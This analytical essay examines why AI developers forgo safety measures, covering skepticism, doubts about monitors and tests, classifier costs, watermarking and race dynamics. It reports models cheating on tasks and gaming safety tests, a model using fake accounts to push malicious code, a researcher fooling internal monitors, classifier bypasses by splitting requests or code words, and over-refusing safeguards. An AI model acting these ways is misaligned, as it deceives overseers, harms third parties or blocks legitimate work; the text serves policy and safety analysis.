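A developer can sincerely disbelieve in a risk because disbelief serves its interests. Mistral would suffer if a slowdown froze the current ranking of companies, and LeCun was raising $1 billion in June for a rival approach to AI (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). Mistral, in turn, accuses "some incumbents" of pushing for regulation that would favor them, and France's finance minister sees self-interest in companies that want everyone behind them to slow down. These interests don't show that either side is wrong or insincere.

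Skepticism about extinction doesn't require a commercial motive, since people who don't speak for a frontier developer also express it. Michael Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at a French public research institute, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026). Marcus also rejects the idea of extinction by 2030, though he sees many real risks. A particular executive may still have a commercial motive for skepticism.

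A more revealing sign that an executive's beliefs follow the company's interests is inconsistency, such as describing its models as powerful to customers and investors but as harmless to regulators. Mensch expects Mistral's next model to narrow the American lead "very significantly" and says its models can find the same flaws as Mythos, but he calls warnings of extreme risk a distraction. These statements are compatible, since a model could be excellent at finding software flaws and pose no threat of extinction, but they make it harder for Mistral to argue that it needs no serious tests for cyberattacks.

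Mensch objects that little evidence connects language models to biological weapons, but a developer can look for such evidence by testing its own models. A developer that doubted the risk for scientific reasons would have good reason to run the tests and publish a reassuring result. The Future of Life Institute found almost nothing to assess in Mistral's work on dangerous capabilities. This is consistent with the company preferring not to know, but also with it having too few people to run the tests.

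Some opponents of a slowdown don't rely on disbelief in catastrophic risk. Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, told Reuters that the debate was irrelevant for European firms because they first need to catch up, a reason that would hold however likely catastrophe is. Opponents of a slowdown can also still support other safety measures. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants to accelerate but endorsed Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies.

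If a developer disbelieves in catastrophic risk only because of its commercial interest, the underlying cause is probably cost or competition. More evidence of danger would then do little by itself, because the developer would have the same motive to explain it away.

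## Doubt that the measures work

A developer can take the risk of catastrophe seriously and still not use a safety measure because it doubts the measure would help much. In the formula, such a developer estimates a high p, the probability of the harm, but a low e, the share of the risk the measure would remove. A convincing demonstration that the measure works should change its mind, but another frightening incident won't. A company that dismisses the danger sees no reason to adopt even a measure that works perfectly.

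A developer might expect little from a safety measure for three reasons. The measure may fail, as when attackers get past a filter. It may work without anyone being able to confirm that it does. Or it may work as intended but change little, because the people it stops can use a less protected model instead.

### Measures that fail

The technical doubts are most serious for methods that try to catch a model acting against its developer's intentions. Interpretability researchers study the inside of a neural network to work out what its computations represent. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the text a model writes while working through a task, before it answers or acts. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute questioned both methods. One argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main strategy because "detection is not prevention", because it addresses most problems rather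 than all of them, and because it focuses on the model's internals and ignores the circumstances in which people use the model. The panel also doubted that chain-of-thought text shows a model's actual reasoning, since that text is itself a product of training.

Detection does prevent harm when somebody can act on it in time, so the slogan is correct but incomplete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the dangers the company's models pose, distinguishes monitors that review an agent's actions afterwards from barriers that block an action, such as sandboxes. Reviewing afterwards may be enough if an agent has made a bad change to some code, because engineers can undo it, but it is too late if the agent has sent the model's weights to a stranger. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on detection alone, but a much weaker reason not to use it.

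The monitors also have weaknesses. In June, METR (2026) described how one of its researchers, acting as a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled Anthropic's internal monitors with modest effort, though current models would find this very hard. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Developers typically have one AI agent check another's actions and the text it uses to plan them, so this monitoring depends on the text staying informative. UK AISI writes that "alignment is not solved" and concludes that oversight has become more important.

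Safety measures can also fail simply because they aren't running. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The company hadn't noticed the gap at the time, and it later rated some chemical and biological risks as worse. The gap is a reason to check that classifiers are running, but it gives other developers no reason to do without them.

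This doubt is better justified for open-weight models because users can retrain them. Their developers may reasonably expect refusal training to do little to stop a determined criminal, though they can expect removing hazardous material from the training data to help more.

### Tests that models recognize

Developers rely on tests to learn whether their other safety measures have worked, so a flaw in the tests casts doubt on those measures too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) states, "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." The company uses fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that look for misbehavior, and it explains where each falls short. One problem is that newer models can often tell a test from real use and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly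 detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

The effect of this on a model's behavior is harder to determine. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat on a task. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

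In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the other.

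These findings may be compatible, because peralice's added line also hinted at a purpose by mentioning behavior. If so, the distortion comes mainly from the model's guess about what the testers are looking for, and it can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A developer therefore can't correct for it by assuming that every test result is too flattering.

In July, during one of AISI's tests of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend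 that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they knew they were being evaluated. If the people closest to the tests can't settle this, other developers have some excuse for doubting that the training works.

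### Low risk, but not because of the safeguards

Anthropic claimed in its August report that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

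The three reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the published review still contains the criticism, so it is hard to dismiss the review as too friendly.

A rival would be confusing two quantities in the formula if it took all this as proof that Anthropic's safeguards aren't worth copying. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much damage, then p is low, and even an excellent safeguard would have little to prevent. That doesn't show how well the safeguard would work with a more capable model. The risk may not stay low for long, either. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, the group again agreed that catastrophic risk from the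 July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, thinks verification is premature in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies' claims about this are too imprecise to verify or disprove. A model that scores well on an alignment benchmark may only have learned in training to do well on such benchmarks.

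### When a less protected model is available

The third doubt is that even a measure that works may not reduce harm. If someone can get the help one model refuses from an equally capable one, the refusal only changes which model contributes to the harm.

Like the claim that one's own model adds little danger, this argument is strongest when a fast follower makes it. No other model matches the leading one for some months, and in that time software makers can fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. Some people also give up after a refusal. The argument doesn't apply to stolen weights or to an agent that gets out of control inside the company, because in those cases no user is choosing between models.

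The formula can account for people who switch to other models. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of the risk from a model, but 70% of that blocked risk returns through other models. The filter then removes 27% of the risk (0.9 × 0.3). Removing all the risk would be worth $50 million to the hypothetical developer introduced earlier, so this filter is worth $13.5 million. That is more than its direct cost of $8 million but less than its total cost of $23 million, which includes losses to rivals. If no comparable model were available, the filter would be worth $45 million.

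This calculation makes the argument look stronger than it is. Much of the filter's value to the developer comes from avoiding its own losses, such as lawsuits, and when a criminal uses a rival's model, the victims will probably sue the rival. A developer that cares only about its own losses therefore gets most of the filter's benefit however careless other developers are. The argument works only for a developer that cares about harm to strangers, and that developer should also worry that people refused by other models will turn to its own.

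If every developer accepted the argument that a lone safeguard doesn't help, all of them could drop their safeguards and point to the others. Some companies' safety frameworks already include clauses that let them apply the frameworks less strictly when competitors lack similar practices, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute objected to these clauses. Such a clause may reflect doubt that a lone safeguard helps, or it may reflect fear of losing business. The same is true of the claim that one company's pause would achieve nothing. The two motives would lead to different choices if a careless rival won no customers. A developer with sincere doubts would still want to relax its safeguards, while one that feared for its business would have no reason to.

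### What an imperfect measure is worth

Most of these doubts lower e without bringing it near zero. The hypothetical developer's threshold was 46% of the risk, so a safeguard that removes only half the risk is still worth having. If the measure cost only $1 million in total, removing just over 2% would be enough. A developer can therefore reasonably reject an expensive measure because it works badly, but a cheap one only if it thinks the measure hardly works.

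A developer that is sincerely unsure whether a measure works, rather than convinced that it doesn't, has a reason to spend money on finding out. Suppose it sees an even chance that the measure removes 80% of the risk and an even chance that it removes nothing. On average the measure removes 40%, which is worth $20 million, so the developer declines if it costs $23 million. Now suppose a trial could first show whether the measure works. Half the time, the developer would learn that the measure is worth $40 million and gain $17 million by adopting it, so it should be willing to pay up to $8.5 million for the trial. Real trials are less conclusive, especially if models can detect them, so they are worth less.

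A bad measure can occasionally be worse than none, in which case e is below zero. For example, a developer that trusts a flawed test may release a model it would otherwise have held back. This is a concern for alignment tests, and developers can reduce the risk by publishing a test's weaknesses along with its results and by not basing a release decision on the test alone.

The evidence is more encouraging for safeguards against misuse, since the gap FAR.AI measured between developers suggests that sustained effort improves protection. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic put very strong biological safeguards on its models because of concerning results in uplift trials, and that it has blocked potential attempts to misuse them for bioweapons. Amodei was answering a critic and had good reason to present the safeguards favorably. No similar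 comparison between developers shows that effort improves protection against a model with goals of its own, so doubt about those protections is easier to defend.

### Who acts on their doubts

A developer that accepts the danger but doubts that the known measures work should fund better ones, or at least publish its reasons. The companies that do this are mostly the ones that already use the measures. OpenAI, for example, publishes the limits of its alignment tests. In September it also released examples of its models misbehaving. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reported the company's view that the industry hadn't solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

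Anthropic lists as one limitation of its risk assessment that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had started giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Under the new arrangement, the company can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis, although it could have vetoed publication of the October review.

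The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with substantial records of safety research and support for outside researchers, but found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. Z.ai builds some safety research into its products, and Alibaba Cloud discloses more than its peers about its models' misaligned behavior. The institute's reviewers saw little sign that xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral engaged with existential safety or had a credible strategy. A company that took the danger seriously and had only lost faith in the available measures would not normally behave this way.

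A company that has not publicly questioned a safety measure may still doubt that it works, and it has some excuse, because leading developers often publish too little detail. Cotra observes that competitors find it legally and socially hard to share detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's methods mainly from public documents, which are rarely detailed enough to be as useful as they could be. A small safety team may therefore not know whether a rival's monitoring would work on its own models. This excuse is much weaker for misuse safeguards, since outsiders have tested several developers' defenses and published the results. A company without such defenses would have to explain why defenses that hold up elsewhere would fail on its own models.

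## Direct cost and delay

A developer that believes the danger is real and trusts a safety measure to work may still decide that the measure costs too much. Direct costs are those a developer would bear even if it had no rivals. They include computing, specialist staff, income lost while a release is delayed to add safeguards, and income lost when users give up on AI altogether after too many refusals.

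Companies rarely publish what their safety measures cost, but Anthropic has published figures for two versions of its constitutional classifiers. The second version cost much less than the first.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

The "constitution" is a written set of rules about what a model may discuss. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. Anthropic uses a language model to write examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, then trains classifiers to tell them apart. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through.

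The system blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. They covered only chemical weapons. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, and an early prototype designed mainly for robustness refused about 44%.

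A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that attackers could get past the first design by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces or having the model answer in code words. Checking the request and answer together caught more of these attacks but took 50% more computation. The new system saved computation mainly by screening in two stages. A probe, a simple formula that looks for signs of harmful content in the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and sends only the suspicious part, roughly 5.5%, to a full classifier. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already done most of it.

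| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer checked separately | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer checked together | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The last figure for weaknesses is approximate because the testers found only one in about 198,000 attempts. The computing figure is consistent with Anthropic's summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. 3.5% of the old 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%, and the summary reports roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0. The summary also claims an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. In the table, refusals fall by only about a third from the first design to the last.

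Dario Amodei gives a higher estimate of the computing cost. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models and cut into Anthropic's margins. A classifier of a given size adds a larger percentage to the cost of running a small model than a large one, which may explain part of the difference.

### Refusals, staff and time

Computing became cheaper, but wrongly refused requests became a bigger problem in 2026. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, the model's safeguards passed requests on some sensitive topics to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above. But Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many more harmless requests than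 at any earlier launch.

Fable 5's safeguards hindered scientists most. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which the model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with the safeguards active. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, admitted that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals. By August the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, though it still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

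Better judgement about what to refuse can reduce refusals of harmless requests without letting many more harmful ones through. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how Claude models responded to biological sequences, some of them toxins and some harmless. Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins, a difference within the margin of error, but only 7% of the harmless sequences.

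Staff costs are harder to put in dollars. The first classifier paper has about 40 authors and the second has 29, though many of them probably spent only part of their time on the work. Anthropic also invited 405 outsiders to test the early prototype by attacking it. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours and earned $95,000 in rewards. A frontier developer can easily afford the rewards, but it may struggle to find enough people who can build and maintain such a system.

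There is less evidence on delay. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it had spent "the past few months" improving the safeguards so that it could offer everyone the capabilities it had previously restricted to a few users. A company without rivals would lose only the extra income from the new model during such a wait, because customers would go on paying for the older one.

Anthropic also shortened the delay by accepting more false alarms. It said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". A developer can therefore launch earlier with filters that raise more false alarms, or later with more precise ones.

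### Did cost keep others from adopting classifiers?

If the price of a measure falls steeply and other developers still don't adopt it, the price probably wasn't stopping them. Amodei wrote in January 2026, the month of the second paper, that some but not all other AI companies had classifiers. OpenAI already ran a similar two-stage filter. Six months later, two of the four leading models in FAR.AI's comparison had weak safeguards. Anthropic had adopted its own classifiers in mid-2025, before it published the cheaper design. The cost of computing is now a poor explanation for why a well-funded developer has no classifiers.

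Anthropic's view of how much overhead is acceptable also changed. In 2025 Sharma and colleagues presented the 23.7% overhead as compatible with practical use. A year later Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the overhead and the refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the same system. Both judgements are reasonable, since the same overhead looks worse next to an alternative that needs less. When an executive calls a measure too expensive, it helps to ask what they are comparing it with.

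The test is weaker for the other direct costs. A probe reads the internal activity of one model, so each developer has to train its own and build it into the system that serves its users. That work costs about the same whether a company has one million users or a billion, so it is a heavier burden for Mistral than for Google. Six months is also a short time to hire a team and finish the work.

Smaller developers can now avoid some of that work. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is a constitutional classifier with open weights that labels a prompt safe or unsafe and names the most likely kind of harm. A company would still need to test it with its own model. Attackers can also download it and practice against it in private, so it is unlikely to protect as well as a classifier they can't inspect. Still, the cost of developing a classifier is no longer a good reason for a developer that runs its models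 on its own servers to have no filter.

Price can't explain the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's own classifiers either, because nobody had noticed it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the gap covered 133 million exchanges with contractors.

### OpenAI's text watermark

Sometimes a safety measure's main drawback is that it drives users away. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a watermark for ChatGPT's text but not released it. The watermark slightly changes the model's word choices, leaving a pattern that readers can't see but a detection tool can find. It was 99.9% effective, according to internal documents cited by Gizmodo. The Decoder (2024) adds that the tool had been ready for about a year and that releasing it was reportedly "just a matter of pressing a button".

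In 2023, OpenAI joined other companies in a voluntary commitment to the White House to develop ways for people to know when content comes from AI, as Columbia Journalism Review points out. Developing a watermark arguably satisfied the wording of that commitment, but a detector that nobody outside the company can use does little to help people identify AI content.

OpenAI's surveys, described in a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *4th August 2024* (Willison, 2024), suggest a commercial motive for not watermarking ChatGPT's text. In April 2023, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

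The survey's mention of a rival makes its result hard to classify. Losing users who would switch to an unmarked chatbot is an effect of race pressure, because they would have no reason to leave if every chatbot had a watermark. Losing students who use ChatGPT to cheat is a direct cost. A watermark on every chatbot would remove much of the reason to cheat with one, so even a company without rivals would lose their business. The survey doesn't show how many users belong to each group.

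OpenAI gave other reasons in public. It said the watermark held up well against local changes such as paraphrasing, but that people could defeat it by translating the text or having another model rewrite it. Bengio and colleagues agree that people can often remove or alter watermarks. This is a stronger argument against relying on the watermark to catch professional propagandists than against using it to catch students who put little effort into avoiding detection. OpenAI also worried that detection would stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in a second language. That risk to legitimate users would remain even if every company used a watermark.

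TechSpot quotes OpenAI as saying that it "continue[d] to consider" the method while researching alternatives. OpenAI did more with images, adding a record to DALL-E 3 images that shows whether and how someone has edited them. Google introduced a text watermark in Gemini in 2024, so at least one large developer could bear the cost, though Google earns most of its money from advertising and may have had less to lose if some users left. This evidence doesn't establish which reason was decisive at OpenAI. But the company had a working tool and could afford to run it, so computing cost and lack of technical skill are not plausible explanations.

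### When outsiders bear the harm

The two surveys also show why a company may leave even an affordable measure unused. Much of the benefit of a watermark goes to teachers, editors and readers, while the company that adds it loses customers. Economists call this a market failure because the product's price excludes part of its cost to society. Amodei similarly calls the incentive to drop classifiers a "classic negative externalities problem".

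Lawsuits can make the company pay for some of this harm and so raise L, the loss it counts as its own. But Bengio and colleagues explain that lawsuits are unreliable because victims may be unable to trace an injury to a particular design choice, and because responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the company that built an application on it and the person who used it. How well existing liability law can handle these problems remains uncertain.

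Suppose the developer from the earlier example spends $1 billion a year on running its models. Classifiers would have cost it $237 million a year at the 2025 overhead and would cost about $10 million a year at a 1% overhead. As before, the chance of a disaster that year is 0.5%, the measure removes 40% of the risk, and the disaster would cost the world $100 billion.

| Share of the harm the developer counts | L | Value of the classifiers to it | Adopts at $237 million? | Adopts at $10 million? |
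|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $100 billion | $200 million | No | Yes |
| A tenth | $10 billion | $20 million | No | Yes |
| A twenty-fifth | $4 billion | $8 million | No | No |

At the old price, the classifiers would not have been worth buying even for a developer that counted all of the harm. Their benefit to the world is 20 times their cost at the new price, but the developer in the last row still declines them. The numbers are invented and leave out staff, refusals and rivals, but they show that a lower price may not be enough to persuade a developer when most of the harm falls on other people.

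The developer in the last row needn't be unusually callous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists "corporate indifference", in which companies accept known risks when profits are at stake, among the things that make AI more dangerous. Managers who care somewhat about strangers but answer to investors could make the same decision, since they may see the computing bill every month and never see an estimate of the harm to outsiders.

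### The costs of too much caution

Developers can reply that caution also harms outsiders. When a model refuses to help a biologist with a vaccine, the patients who would have received it lose out too, and most of them aren't the company's customers. Months spent on safeguards can also delay medical or scientific benefits. A company that ignores harm to strangers may also ignore benefits to them, so the market could in principle produce too much caution as well as too little.

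In practice, the pressure on a company comes mostly from users who object to its safeguards, because people whom a filter might save from a future attack don't know who they are and can't complain in advance. Users complained about Fable 5's refusals within days, and two months later Anthropic had loosened the model's biology safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also apologized for having hidden another of the model's safeguards, which restricted work on developing advanced language models.

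The developers' argument is strongest against blunt measures, and some alternatives burden legitimate users less. Anthropic offers approved biologists a version of the model without the restrictions. It has also started asking Claude to assess the safety of each conversation after responding, which takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the text. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports that this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A false alarm need not interrupt a scientist's work. But because the assessment comes after the answer, it can help Anthropic stop a long campaign of misuse but can't stop Claude from giving someone a dangerous recipe in that answer.

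## Competition and race pressure

A developer that has ample resources for a safety measure may still leave it out because its rivals do. The test for this race pressure, r in the formula, is whether the developer would adopt the measure if every rival did too. Any executive can claim that it would, and outsiders can seldom check because the rivals haven't adopted the measure. It therefore helps to know how much carelessness competition alone could produce among people who would all rather be careful.

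### A model of two racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

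A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the maximum μ is small, a team can overtake a more skilled rival by dropping its precautions, but if μ is large, it usually can't.

The only drawback of precautions in this model is that they slow development. A team without rivals would always choose complete safety, so race pressure alone causes any shortfall.

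Suppose two teams race with e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at complete safety, with an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by a point, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff. But it also takes on an extra one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. Both teams therefore cut their precautions. Winning becomes less valuable as safety falls, so the gain from further cuts shrinks until it equals the loss when both teams reach s = 0.5, at which point half of these races end in disaster.

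Both teams are worse off after cutting safety. With complete safety, each had a 50% chance of a safe win. Now each has a 25% chance, and a team that returned to complete safety alone would lower its chance to 12.5%.

If μ is 2, a one-point cut in safety raises the chance of winning by only half a point. That is worth no more than it costs, so both teams stay completely safe. But this depends on their ignorance. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

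| Teams | μ | e | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the second row, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability. A weak team expects to lose, and its lack of precautions matters only if it wins, so it gives up most of its safety for a better chance of winning. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 can maintain a safety level of at most 0.3, because at any higher level the second team would gain by skipping precautions to overtake it. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

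In the model, having no information is never more dangerous than having partial or full information, though full information is safer than partial information in the fourth row. Developers today are closest to the last column, since they publish their models' test scores and can try each other's products. The dangerous information in the model is about capability, so this is not an argument against openness about safety. A company that could confirm that its rival spends a month on testing would have less reason to skip its own tests.

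The model also assumes a single race with one winner. Real developers release new systems every few months and share a market, so losing one round is rarely final. This should weaken race pressure, except at companies whose leaders believe, as some seem to, that someone will soon gain an irreversible lead.

### Reluctant racers

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply similar reasoning to companies. They argue that competition can lead developers to invest less in safety than they otherwise would, and that many developers would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society. If so, responsible development is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each developer thinks it does better by defecting. Cooperation is easier if developers trust each other, gain a lot from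 cooperating, lose little when others defect, gain little by defecting themselves, and all suffer if nobody cooperates.

The argument depends largely on the assumption that developers would take a precaution if all their rivals did. A company that would skip it even then does not face a collective action problem and must have another reason. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework, doubts that the assumption holds for all of Anthropic's rivals. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that some companies close behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

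Reluctant developers could try to agree among themselves, but competition law may discourage them, because an agreement to delay products can look like an illegal restriction of output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even the possibility of a competition case may deter companies from working together on safety, and notes that Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 to clarify what they allow. This legal risk is a reason not to sign a joint pause, but it doesn't stop a company from adopting a safety measure by itself.

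### How people behave in a race

The model assumes that teams calculate perfectly. To see how people actually behave, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps, and Unsafe also paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race, so nobody knew when it would finish. The player who had gone further won 100 units of the game's currency.

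Unsafe choices also increased a player's risk of losing everything earned in the race, but this risk applied only to players who won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions: that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. In the fullest analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

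The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

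Researchers need a new experiment to confirm patterns they find after their predictions have failed. This experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show how much caution competition removed, which the counterfactual test requires. And the players risked only their own winnings, while a developer also puts strangers at risk, has a reputation and a board, and must obey the law. The results do make it plausible that decision-makers at companies match a rival's risks even if they have no taste for risk themselves.

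If two players start with the same move, Safe or Unsafe, and then copy each other, they keep making that move. When the maximum risk was 60%, the researchers' simulation of the game favored starting with Unsafe and then copying the other player. When it was 90%, the simulation favored starting with Safe and then copying. Safety frameworks can also differ in whether they start from Safe or Unsafe.

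### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, sets of protections that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the next set in place in time. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes the company's description of the policy as a public promise not to build or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections.

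The first version of Anthropic's promise included a footnote making an exception for extreme emergencies. The second version, from October 2024, made a broader exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

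Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise and separated what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft of model weights by states | Required at higher levels of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
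| If protections aren't ready | Pause, unless a rival has gone ahead without them | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Public reporting | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In it, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Anthropic also promises a serious effort to copy a rival's better protection if the cost is similar, but not necessarily a delay. The policy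 therefore doesn't require a delay when a careless rival is close behind.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has changed its starting position. It used to start with strong future protections and reserve the right to weaken them if other developers didn't follow. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. In the experiment's terms, it has moved from starting safe and copying to something closer to the opposite, though only for protections it hasn't built yet.

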